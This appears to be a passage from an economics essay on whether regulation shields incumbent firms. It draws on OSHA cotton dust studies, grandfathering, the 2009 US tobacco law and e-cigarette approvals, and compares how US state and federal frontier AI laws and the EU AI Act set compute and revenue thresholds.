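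In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a lung disease of textile workers. The standard took effect in summer 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1981. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick studied the monthly returns of fourteen textile companies over twelve months, treating the standard's arrival in 1980 as the event. They found positive abnormal returns for makers of both cotton and man-made fibres. They thought the smelter results were also consistent with an industry that gained from regulation.

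Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, came to a different conclusion. They examined daily stock returns around seventeen events in the standard's development. No single event significantly affected share prices. Together, the events suggested that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton companies lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger companies had no advantage. The estimate is imprecise because the data fit anything from an insignificant loss to the full cost that OSHA had originally predicted.

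Differences in timing probably explain much of the disagreement. Share prices should move when investors change their expectations, and by 1980 investors had known about the tighter limit for two years, so a study of a single event that year would miss most of their reaction. Monthly returns over a whole year also reflect other changes in the textile industry, such as in demand or the price of cotton. These changes affect all fourteen companies at once, so the sample provides much less evidence than fourteen unrelated companies would. The gains for makers of man-made fibres are also ambiguous, because they could have come from more expensive cotton cloth or from a good year for textiles in general.

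Share prices might also have risen because investors had feared the standard would cost firms more than it did. Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that the standard improved workers' health at a much lower cost than people had expected. If investors were already learning this in 1980, they could have bid up the shares even though the standard still reduced profits.

Hughes and colleagues provide the better evidence on cotton dust because they followed the news much more closely. Daily returns have weaknesses too, since news often leaks before the official date and the sum of seventeen small estimates is uncertain. Hahn also thought that their work, which did not cover the smelters, cast doubt on Maloney and McCormick's conclusions.

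The cotton dust standard was an imperfect test of Buchanan and Tullock's argument because it limited the dust in a mill's air, not the amount of cloth or the number of mills. As in Salop and Scheffman's model, a mill could gain only if the standard raised the price of cloth by more than it raised the mill's own costs. A large price increase was unlikely because competition was growing from foreign mills, which did not have to meet the standard.

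Feroz and colleagues studied the accounts of textile and clothing companies from 1974 to 1991 and found that the surviving companies used their assets and spending more efficiently after 1981, while smaller companies bore more of the cost disadvantage. They attribute the efficiency gains to the standard pushing mills to buy modern machinery. But the number of companies fell throughout the period, including the years before the standard took effect. Weak companies are the most likely to disappear, so the survivors might have become more efficient without the standard.

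A broader study supports the idea that such rules can shift wealth between firms. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, related profits and wages in American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 to the burden of workplace safety and pollution rules, letting the effect vary with firm size, union membership and region. Large unionised firms in the North and Midwest appeared to gain at the expense of small non-union firms in the South and West. The result is only suggestive, because the data are industry averages and Bartel and Thomas had to use fines as a proxy for the cost of complying with workplace safety rules. They also point out that unions can win part of a rent as higher wages, which would not show up in share prices.

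Share prices do not always fall when companies face new rules. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* found no noticeable fall in the shares of 35 electricity companies after President George H. W. Bush announced new pollution proposals in June 1989. Investors may have expected customers to bear the cost, but the lack of a fall is not evidence that the companies would earn rents from the rules.

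### When a limit raises profits

The profit of 144 in the example requires both closed entry and a limit that binds, meaning one that forces firms to produce less than they otherwise would. A quota of 12 units would change nothing, because no firm makes more than 10. A binding limit can still hurt the firms if it raises their costs too much. If the average cost of making 8 units were 45, each firm would lose 5 on every unit even at the higher price.

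Buyers must also lack a good substitute. If they can import as much of the product as they want at 25, the domestic price cannot rise above 25, and each firm under the quota earns 8 × (25 − 22) = 24. If imports cost 21, each firm loses 8. In a 1999 essay for the Cato Institute, Yandle cited the logging limits that protected the northern spotted owl as an example of a simple output restriction that served private interests. The limits applied to millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest. Owners of private forests could gain only to the extent that builders could not buy timber elsewhere or use other materials.

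Finally, the state must leave the rent with the firms rather than take it through an auction, a tax or an annual licence fee. A fee of 144 would remove each firm's entire profit without changing the price or the amount of pollution, while a fee of 50 would leave each firm with 94. Leading AI developers could earn scarcity rents from a joint slowdown in development only if it met the same conditions.

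## Grandfathering and the politics of tougher rules for newcomers

A costly rule protects existing firms best when they do not have to obey it. In the earlier example of three incumbents and one outsider, a compliance cost of 100 for every firm raised each incumbent's profit from 256 to 300. If the law exempts the incumbents, the cost still keeps the outsider away and each incumbent earns 400. Exempt incumbents also have no reason to keep the cost moderate, because they gain from any cost high enough to deter the outsider.

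Grandfathering means exempting existing firms, plants or products from a new rule, or giving them longer to comply. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) lists examples from American laws on air, water, waste, workplace safety, consumer products and buildings. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) points out that the owner of a lawnmower can use it for as long as it runs, however strict the emission standards for later models become.

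### Why legislators put the burden on newcomers

*The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) compares lawmaking to a market in which interest groups demand certain kinds of rules and legislators supply them. Existing firms demand barriers to entry. Congress would find it awkward to ban new factories outright, but it can impose higher costs on them.

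Legislators have their own reasons to support strict standards for new plants, which let them protect the people they already represent and put most of the cost on what Keohane and colleagues call "unbuilt factories". An unbuilt factory has no workers who might lose their jobs, and its future owner may not yet know that the rule matters. Environmental groups often support such standards too, because they see them as progress.

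Ordinary voters sometimes benefit from grandfathering. In the 1960s, California's car owners defeated proposals that would have made them fit pollution controls to the cars they already had. Stavins cites this as an example of owners organising to protect themselves, while future buyers of new cars had no comparable group. Buyers may also hardly notice the cost of pollution controls in the price of a new car, but they would notice a bill for altering an old one.

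Some newcomers already have a foothold when rules are being written, so they can lobby against terms that favor incumbents. From 1968 the US government limited peak-hour flights at four busy airports, and a committee of airlines shared out the takeoff and landing slots. In 1986 the Federal Aviation Administration made the slots tradable and gave them to the airlines that already held them. At congressional hearings beforehand, the large airlines supported this plan, while smaller airlines that wanted to expand, including People's Express, asked the government to auction many of the slots or distribute them by lottery. Keohane and colleagues treat this as evidence that companies' positions follow their interests.

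A stricter standard for new plants also affects established companies that want to build. A company with no plans to expand gains the most, because it pays nothing and its competitors find it harder to grow. Some rules reduce the burden on companies that already have plants. Under one US air pollution programme, a company could open a new source of pollution without meeting the usual standard for new sources if it cut emissions by at least as much at an existing source nearby, which a newcomer did not have.

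Keohane and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had barely tested these explanations. Most studies measured what firms stood to gain from a rule, and hardly any measured how much the firms spent lobbying for it.

### What votes in Congress show

The main statistical evidence comes from votes in the 1970s on the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws. *An Acid Test for Congress?*, by the Brookings Institution economist Robert Crandall, summarises his analysis of these votes. Votes for strict controls came mainly from the richer, slow-growing states of the industrial Midwest and Northeast. These states had many old factories, and the strictest standards applied to new ones, which companies were more likely to build in the South and West.

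Pashigian (1985), in *Environmental regulation*, studied a policy that restricted new pollution in places where the air was still clean. Crandall reports that its support came mostly from members of Congress from northeastern cities. Their constituents had little to gain from cleaner air in distant states but had an interest in keeping factories from moving there.

The coal industry provided another motive. In 1977 Congress in effect required new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. A 1978 government study estimated that this would raise electricity rates by up to 11 percent in the Southwest but by only 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest. Midwestern power companies also lost their main reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. Crandall describes the coalition behind these laws as defenders of declining industries,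 producers of high-sulphur coal and environmentalists, a group that closely resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

Economic conditions in a state predicted its representatives' votes much better than environmental conditions did, and concern for local health does not easily explain the vote on clean air in distant places. Both points weaken the alternative explanation, that richer voters might care more about clean air and that the industrial states had plenty of pollution to worry about.

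The votes are weaker evidence of what companies wanted, because a representative may protect local jobs without any company asking for help, and unions had their own reasons to keep old plants open. Keohane and colleagues add that legislators trade votes, so a member may support a bill she dislikes in return for help with another. They also cite a study of water pollution laws by Robert Leone and John Jackson, who found that legislators with a paper producer in their district opposed stricter controls even when that producer would have gained on its competitors. If producers had wanted the controls in order to hurt rivals, some of those legislators should have voted for them.

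Individual companies have sometimes behaved as the theory predicts. When the government reduced the lead in petrol in the 1980s, refiners with large plants, which could remove lead fairly cheaply, supported the system of tradable permits, while refiners with smaller plants fought it. The two largest makers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, supported a ban largely because they were best placed to develop substitutes. The companies that supported these rules wanted them to cost competitors more, and could gain from them without an exemption.

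### When it makes sense to exempt existing firms

Governments also have good reasons to treat old and new plants differently. A safety device is often much cheaper to include in a factory's plans than to add later. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) give this retrofitting cost as the usual reason for exempting old plants.

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) worked out when grandfathering is justified. Suppose a factory has a safety device that leaves a 7 percent chance of an accident, and regulators learn that an accident would cause $700,000 of harm. A better device costs $20,000 and would reduce the chance to 5 percent. If the factory keeps the old device, the expected harm is $49,000 (7 percent of $700,000). If it buys the new one, the total cost is $55,000 ($20,000 plus expected harm of $35,000), so society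 is better off if the factory keeps the old device. A new factory has no old device to rely on, so it should install the better one.

Shavell then allowed for other costs. Taken together, his conditions imply that the government should exempt the existing firm if

C + T − S − M > (p₀ − p₁)h

Here C is the price of the new device and T is the cost of fitting it into an existing plant. S is what the firm can get for the old device, and M is what it saves by no longer maintaining it. The chance of an accident is p₀ with the old device and p₁ with the new one, and h is the harm an accident would cause. The left side is the net cost of switching and the right side is the expected harm that switching would prevent. Shavell's own figures show how easily the answer changes:

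| Situation | Net cost of switching | Expected harm prevented | Exempt the old firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 | Yes |
| Same, but the old device costs $9,000 to maintain | $11,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Same as the first, but the old device resells for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Harm of $900,000, with a better device | $22,000 | $27,000 | No |
| Same, plus $8,000 to fit the device | $30,000 | $27,000 | Yes |
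| Same, but fitting costs only $1,000 during a renovation | $23,000 | $27,000 | No |

The argument depends on the old precaution being durable. A scrubber keeps working for years, but a firm has to pay for each tank inspection even if it inspected the tank last year. Shavell therefore saw no case for exempting existing firms from rules about inspections or driving speeds. If a firm has never taken any precaution, the new one would bring its full benefit, and only the cost of fitting it can justify an exemption.

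Shavell compared only the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent. He did not count what buyers lose if unequal costs keep new firms out and prices rise. An exemption that passes his test could still be a mistake in a market with few firms.

Defenders of exemptions also argue that it is unfair to change the rules after people have invested. Hsu (2006) reports that this was part of the case for exempting existing plants in 1977, along with a fear that sudden changes would discourage investment. Shavell accepted that a firm should often keep equipment it bought to comply with an earlier rule, but he was sceptical about the effect on investment. A firm that meets a safety standard usually does not pay for the harm it still causes, so dangerous industries already tend to attract too much investment. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness does not justify exemptions without significant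 limits. Exemptions may also seem unfair to newcomers, who have to meet a stricter standard than their competitors.

An exemption may also encourage firms to put off precautions until they are regulated. According to *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of research from law, economics and political science, preferential treatment for existing users removes their incentive to cut pollution before regulation arrives. Shavell replied that this matters little where the state already controls how much care firms take. His reply is much less convincing for an industry the state has never regulated, because firms there choose their own precautions.

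A time limit can meet some of these objections. Shavell noted that old equipment usually becomes more expensive to maintain while new equipment improves, so the case for an exemption weakens over time. Some exemptions can reasonably be permanent, such as one for a house built too close to a road, because moving the house will always be expensive. Huber distinguishes exemptions that expire on a fixed date from those that end when the owner does something, such as rebuilding a plant. Owners can prolong the second kind by not taking that step. Some AI laws give models already on the market a grace period that ends on a fixed date.

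A legislature may have to choose between a law with an exemption and no law at all. When Congress created a wilderness area in New Mexico in 2009, it let twelve ranchers keep grazing up to 1,700 cattle there. A concession like this can win over determined opponents with little harm to the public. Exempting a whole industry's existing plants does far more harm, but even that may be worthwhile if the alternative is to leave new plants unregulated too. In *Grandfathering Coal*, Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues (2016) attribute the exemption for existing American power plants to political compromises of this kind. It is hard to know whether a stricter bill would have failed, and firms that want an exemption have a strong incentive to claim that it would.

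### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The US Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 combines most of these elements. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes and certain other tobacco products. Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of the country's cigarettes, had supported FDA regulation for most of the decade and had negotiated over an earlier version of the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a public-health group. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law. Opponents called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because new limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win Marlboro's customers.

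The law treats products differently depending on when they reached the market. A product on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 can stay on sale without the FDA's permission. A later product can use a route called substantial equivalence if its maker shows that it has the same characteristics as an eligible older product, or that any differences do not raise different questions of public health. Any other new product generally needs a full application showing that its sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start.

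Cigarette makers could usually use the easier route because they had many older cigarettes to compare new ones with. A product introduced between February 2007 and March 2011 could stay on sale during the FDA's review if the maker filed its report by the deadline. In its first decisions, announced in June 2013, the FDA cleared two Newport cigarettes made by Lorillard, which had opposed the law, and rejected four other products.

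E-cigarettes faced a much harder test. The 2009 law did not cover them at first, but the FDA extended its authority to them in 2016. Hardly any had been on the American market in February 2007, so their makers had almost nothing to compare them with and needed full applications. Marlboro, which is far more dangerous, needed no such application. The FDA estimated that an application would cost an average of about $130,000 for a liquid and $470,000 for a device. At that rate, a small company with 100 liquids would spend $13 million, though it could save money by using the same evidence for several products.

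By the September 2020 deadline, more than 500 companies had applied for permission to sell over 6 million products, most of them e-cigarettes or liquids. There were fewer serious applicants than these numbers suggest, because each combination of flavour and nicotine strength counts as a separate product. One company, JD Nova, applied for about 4.5 million products, and the FDA refused to review its applications because they were incomplete. The agency rejected more than a million other products, often because the makers of flavoured liquids had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people.

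By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, counting devices and refills separately. They belonged to four companies:

- **British American Tobacco**, which owns R.J. Reynolds and its Vuse brand.
- **Altria**, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, which owns NJOY.
- **Japan Tobacco**, which owns Logic.
- **Juul Labs**, which received its authorisation that month, three years after the FDA had first rejected its products.

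Three of the four are established tobacco companies, but NJOY was independent when it received its first authorisations in 2022. An entrant could therefore get through the process, although Altria, one of the largest incumbents, bought NJOY the following year for about $2.75 billion. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument by two small makers of flavoured liquids that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements during the review.

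### Did the tobacco law protect incumbents?

The e-cigarette record is good evidence that grandfathering can protect established companies. The law allowed existing cigarettes to stay on sale while imposing a large fixed cost on the products most likely to replace them, and few small companies obtained permission to sell. But the law has not kept illegal products off the market. In 2025 Altria estimated that disposable flavoured e-cigarettes, most of them illegal, made up more than 60 percent of the American e-cigarette market. A company that obeys the law may therefore be worse off than one that ignores it.

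Philip Morris did not gain the predicted monopoly in cigarettes themselves. Its share of the market fell from about 50 percent in 2009 to about 46 percent in 2024. Its share might have fallen further without the law, and competition from cheap brands may explain much of the decline. The law may therefore still have given the company some protection, but these figures make the strongest version of the charge hard to believe.

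Philip Morris clearly wanted the law, but protection from rivals was not necessarily its main reason. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied the company's internal documents, concluded in 2005 that it hoped regulation would improve its public image and its position in lawsuits. The New York Times reported in 2016 that Altria, which by then sold e-cigarettes of its own, had drafted a bill to exempt e-cigarettes already on sale from the full application, and that a congressman had introduced it almost word for word. Altria was trying to weaken a barrier that people often assume it had wanted. Congress did not pass the bill.

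The cut-off date does not look as if it was chosen to keep out e-cigarettes either. Members of Congress introduced an earlier version of the bill on 15 February 2007, and the version that became law in 2009 kept that date. Using a past date prevented companies from rushing new cigarettes into shops before the law passed, and e-cigarettes were then almost unknown in the United States. The date became a serious barrier only in 2016, when the FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes and concluded that it had no power to change it.

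The evidence for capture is weaker still. Philip Morris helped shape the bill, which satisfies part of Carpenter and Moss's definition. But the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association also supported it, for good reasons. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Tobacco companies had sold "light" cigarettes for decades to people who wrongly believed they were safer, and a review before sale could prevent that from happening again. The 2007 exemption covers only this review. The law also banned most flavoured cigarettes, restricted advertising and let the FDA set product standards for both old and new cigarettes.

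Shavell's test offers little defence of that exemption, because an old cigarette is not a durable safety device and keeping it on the market preserves no earlier investment in reducing harm. The political defence is better. The law expressly forbids the FDA to ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, which suggests that Congress was unlikely to remove existing brands. A law that could at least block dangerous new products may have been the best that public-health groups could get.

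This defence is most open to dispute in the case of e-cigarettes. Young people took them up quickly while the FDA was still postponing its reviews, and by 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students had used one in the past month. By 2024 the figure was about 8 percent, though the pandemic and a higher legal age for buying tobacco probably contributed to the fall. Someone who gives most weight to these students has a strong case for a demanding review. But e-cigarettes expose smokers to far fewer toxic chemicals than cigarettes do, and a smoker who would have switched to a rejected product may keep smoking Marlboros. If there are enough such smokers, the rule leads to more deaths as well as less competition, even if nobody designed it to protect Philip Morris.

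## Which AI developers frontier laws cover and exempt

The 2009 tobacco law left old cigarettes on sale and applied its strictest test to new products. American frontier AI laws come closer to the opposite, because they impose their main duties only on companies with large revenues. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and applies regardless of their developers' revenue.

### Compute, revenue and spending tests

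California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law's starting date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

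An earlier New York State Senate text defined large developers by their spending on computing, regardless of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's two tests. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

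The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same tests. Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill includes preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the three state laws as its targets. A month before the bill was introduced, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

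| Law or proposal | Training compute | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Same |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | None |
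| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research and development |

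The EU's lower threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one, based on estimates used in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, put three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as of May 2026. A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold can still try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

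### What small and large developers must do

In all three states, even a small frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

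Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and report regularly on the risks of models they use internally. New York and Illinois charge them for the cost of running the law. The main civil penalties in all three laws also apply only to large developers and start at up to $1 million for a violation. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch".

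The FRONTIER Act would be harsher on small developers. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to any frontier developer, and each day counts as a separate violation. A start-up that published a required report 30 days late could face up to $30 million in penalties.

The tests also disagree about which companies are large, as four invented developers show:

- **Established laboratory.** It earns $10 billion a year, spends $15 billion on AI and has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations.
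- **Funded start-up.** It has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **Small start-up.** It earns $20 million a year, spends $60 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations.
- **Retailer entering AI.** It sells $50 billion of goods a year and has no AI revenue. It has spent $500 million on AI in each of the past two years and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

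| Developer | Three state laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | All duties | Systemic-risk duties | Very large | Covered |
| Funded start-up | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Small start-up | None | Systemic-risk duties | None | Not covered |
| Retailer entering AI | All duties | Systemic-risk duties | Large | Not covered |

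The state laws therefore exempt small companies, whether or not they are new. This is close to the reverse of grandfathering, because most new companies are small. In the earlier four-firm example, exempting the entrant left the incumbents worse off. A large company that enters from another industry is not exempt. Under the affiliate rule, a start-up takes on all the duties once a company with enough revenue buys control of it.

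The laws do include a little grandfathering. A developer must prepare a release report only for a new or substantially modified model, so models already on the market don't require one. But a large developer's safety framework must cover its old frontier models as well as its new ones.

A revenue test can also exempt a well-funded laboratory. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act set a revenue threshold for every frontier developer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could then train frontier models without having any duties. Its example was Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which it valued at $32 billion. The bill's sponsors removed the threshold for the basic duties and added the spending tests. But a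 laboratory that earns less than $50 million in three years still has only the basic duties, however much it spends. Anthropic's framework would cover such a laboratory if it spent heavily, because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

### Growing past the revenue line

A revenue threshold is a problem for growing companies because crossing it brings several duties at once. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 will become large under California law on 1 January 2028, with no grace period. Illinois allows 90 days before the yearly audit requirement applies. The FRONTIER Act would allow 90 days for the safety framework and for registration as well.

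Suppose the extra duties cost $5 million a year and each extra dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit. A company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold then needs another $25 million in yearly revenue to cover their cost. If its revenue is growing by 50 percent a year, it will gain that much in about five weeks. Such a company might postpone a sale from December to January, but it would be unlikely to stop growing to avoid the duties. The threshold matters more to a company whose revenue has leveled off near $500 million.

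The size of the step also depends on how states divide their administrative costs among developers. Illinois charges each large developer a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the act but doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If ten companies split $5 million equally, each pays $500,000, which is 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest and a negligible percentage for the largest. A fee proportional to revenue wouldn't favour any of them.

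### Extending the rules to smaller developers

Lawmakers could later lower the thresholds to cover smaller companies. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law.

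Inflation will also slowly lower the real revenue threshold. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money. The state laws do not adjust the threshold for inflation, while Anthropic's framework would.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes letting the official lower the compute threshold but not raise it. That would help the government deal with smaller but dangerous models, but entrants would be less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

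So far, American bills have tended to drop provisions aimed at smaller developers or cheaper models, and CSIS traces several cases. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models that used 10²⁵ operations and cost $10 million. SB 53 has no such category. New York removed a provision that set a threshold of $5 million in computing for distilled models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. Lawmakers also dropped a provision in an early version of SB 53 that required the attorney general to propose rules for less wealthy developers if their models became dangerous.

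This record makes a sudden extension less likely, but doesn't rule one out. The FDA extended the tobacco law to e-cigarettes seven years after Congress passed it. A severe accident involving a small developer's model could give lawmakers a good reason to extend the AI laws in the same way.

### Customers and open-weight developers

Frontier rules could also burden companies that build on other developers' models. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers. The laws that passed place their duties mainly on the developers of frontier models, and a hospital or software company that buys access to a model has no duties under them. Websites' liability for their vendors was one likely cause of the concentration that followed the GDPR, and these laws create no similar liability for companies that buy access to models.

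Customers who fine-tune a model are probably exempt too. California and New York count someone as a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that adds 10²³ operations to another developer's frontier model has used a thousandth of the threshold. The wording leaves some doubt, because a model's total includes its original training run as well as later changes.

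Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify the model. They matter to competition because a new company can start from a published model instead of paying for its own training run. The state laws do not exempt open-weight developers. One that crosses the compute and revenue thresholds has the same duties as a company that keeps its weights private.

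Some of these duties are harder for open-weight developers to meet. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer reliably monitor how people use the model or withdraw it after an incident, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives in some circumstances. CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement, which was the most serious threat to open release.

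The FRONTIER Act partly revives the problem. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification if the change requires a new risk assessment, so a developer might have to publish a second report before releasing the weights of a model it already sells. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could not fully comply once others had copied the weights. If open-weight developers responded by releasing less, companies that sell access to closed models could gain. Having to publish a report seems too small a burden to make developers release less on its own.

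### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

The American laws may not cover many of the models they were written for. Using training compute estimates for May 2026, CSIS concluded that the tests in California's law would in practice cover only three models and their developers, OpenAI and xAI. None of the three models was from Anthropic or Google.

A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the duties apply only to its frontier models. The company could release a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations without having to produce a release report or a summary of its risk assessment under California law, even if that model were the most capable in the world.

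Dean Ball's prediction that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms depends on developers using more computing power for each new model. If algorithms improve fast enough, developers can build frontier models while staying below the threshold, and it will cover fewer of those models.

A threshold like this could even favour companies with the best algorithms. If a leader needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain level of ability and a less efficient newcomer needs 2 × 10²⁶, only the newcomer must publish a report on its model. The difference is small while the newcomer's revenue is below $500 million, because it has only the basic duties. The difference would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, which has daily penalties.

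Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, would cover more of the leading models, and the size test would still exempt small companies. Anthropic also anticipates later replacing the computing threshold with a capability test. That test would match the risk more closely, but developers could not be sure before training a model whether the law would cover it.

### Rules that copy the leaders' practice

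A law costs leading companies little if it requires what they already do. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, an international set of voluntary commitments and an earlier proposal by Anthropic. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". According to SB 53, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice.

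The legislative history supports this account. New York and California both removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them. New York also dropped a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk. CSIS attributes such changes largely to industry opposition. If this was capture at all, it was closer to corrosive capture than to the kind that bars entry. Lawmakers may also have agreed that the stricter rules were premature.

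A law that codifies what some developers already do can still put their rivals at a disadvantage, as Salop and Scheffman observed of product standards. A developer that already has a safety team and a published framework only has to keep them, while a competitor without them has to build both. Under the American state laws, though, a newcomer doesn't need a framework until it has $500 million in revenue, so the extra cost is more likely to fall on another large company.

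Large AI companies differ in their safety practices. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another organisation gave Anthropic a B− for keeping its international commitments and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. A law that made every large developer match the best one would therefore raise costs most for the companies furthest behind. SB 53 requires less, because each company writes the framework it must follow, and a company that is behind can promise little.

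Illinois goes beyond current practice by requiring a yearly audit of every large developer, including the leaders. Other costs stay down because the three state laws are similar enough that one set of procedures can satisfy most of their requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models nationwide anyway.

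### Compliance costs and the cost of training

Most published estimates of the cost of AI rules cover simpler duties. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels research institute CEPS, looked at the AI Act's planned rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Even the higher setup cost is less than 0.1 percent of $500 million.

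Testing a frontier model for catastrophic risks will cost much more than this, because it requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing. Suppose the programme costs $10 million a year, enough to employ about thirty specialists at $300,000 each. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company that has just qualified as large under the state laws. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the same programme would add 0.3 percent to that spending. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts roughly five companies in that top tier.

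Training costs far more. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million hours of chip time, or roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newer chips lower this cost, but the final training run is only part of the total. CSIS notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for only $6 million, but the experiments and training that preceded it seem to have cost much more.

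Capital is therefore a much larger barrier than the state laws. At these prices, a company needs well over $100 million to reach the laws' compute threshold, and it then owes only the basic duties until it has substantial revenue. The later duties may put off some investors, but they apply only if the company succeeds. A company deciding whether to raise billions of dollars for an uncertain technology will rarely be as close to breaking even as the outsider in the earlier example.

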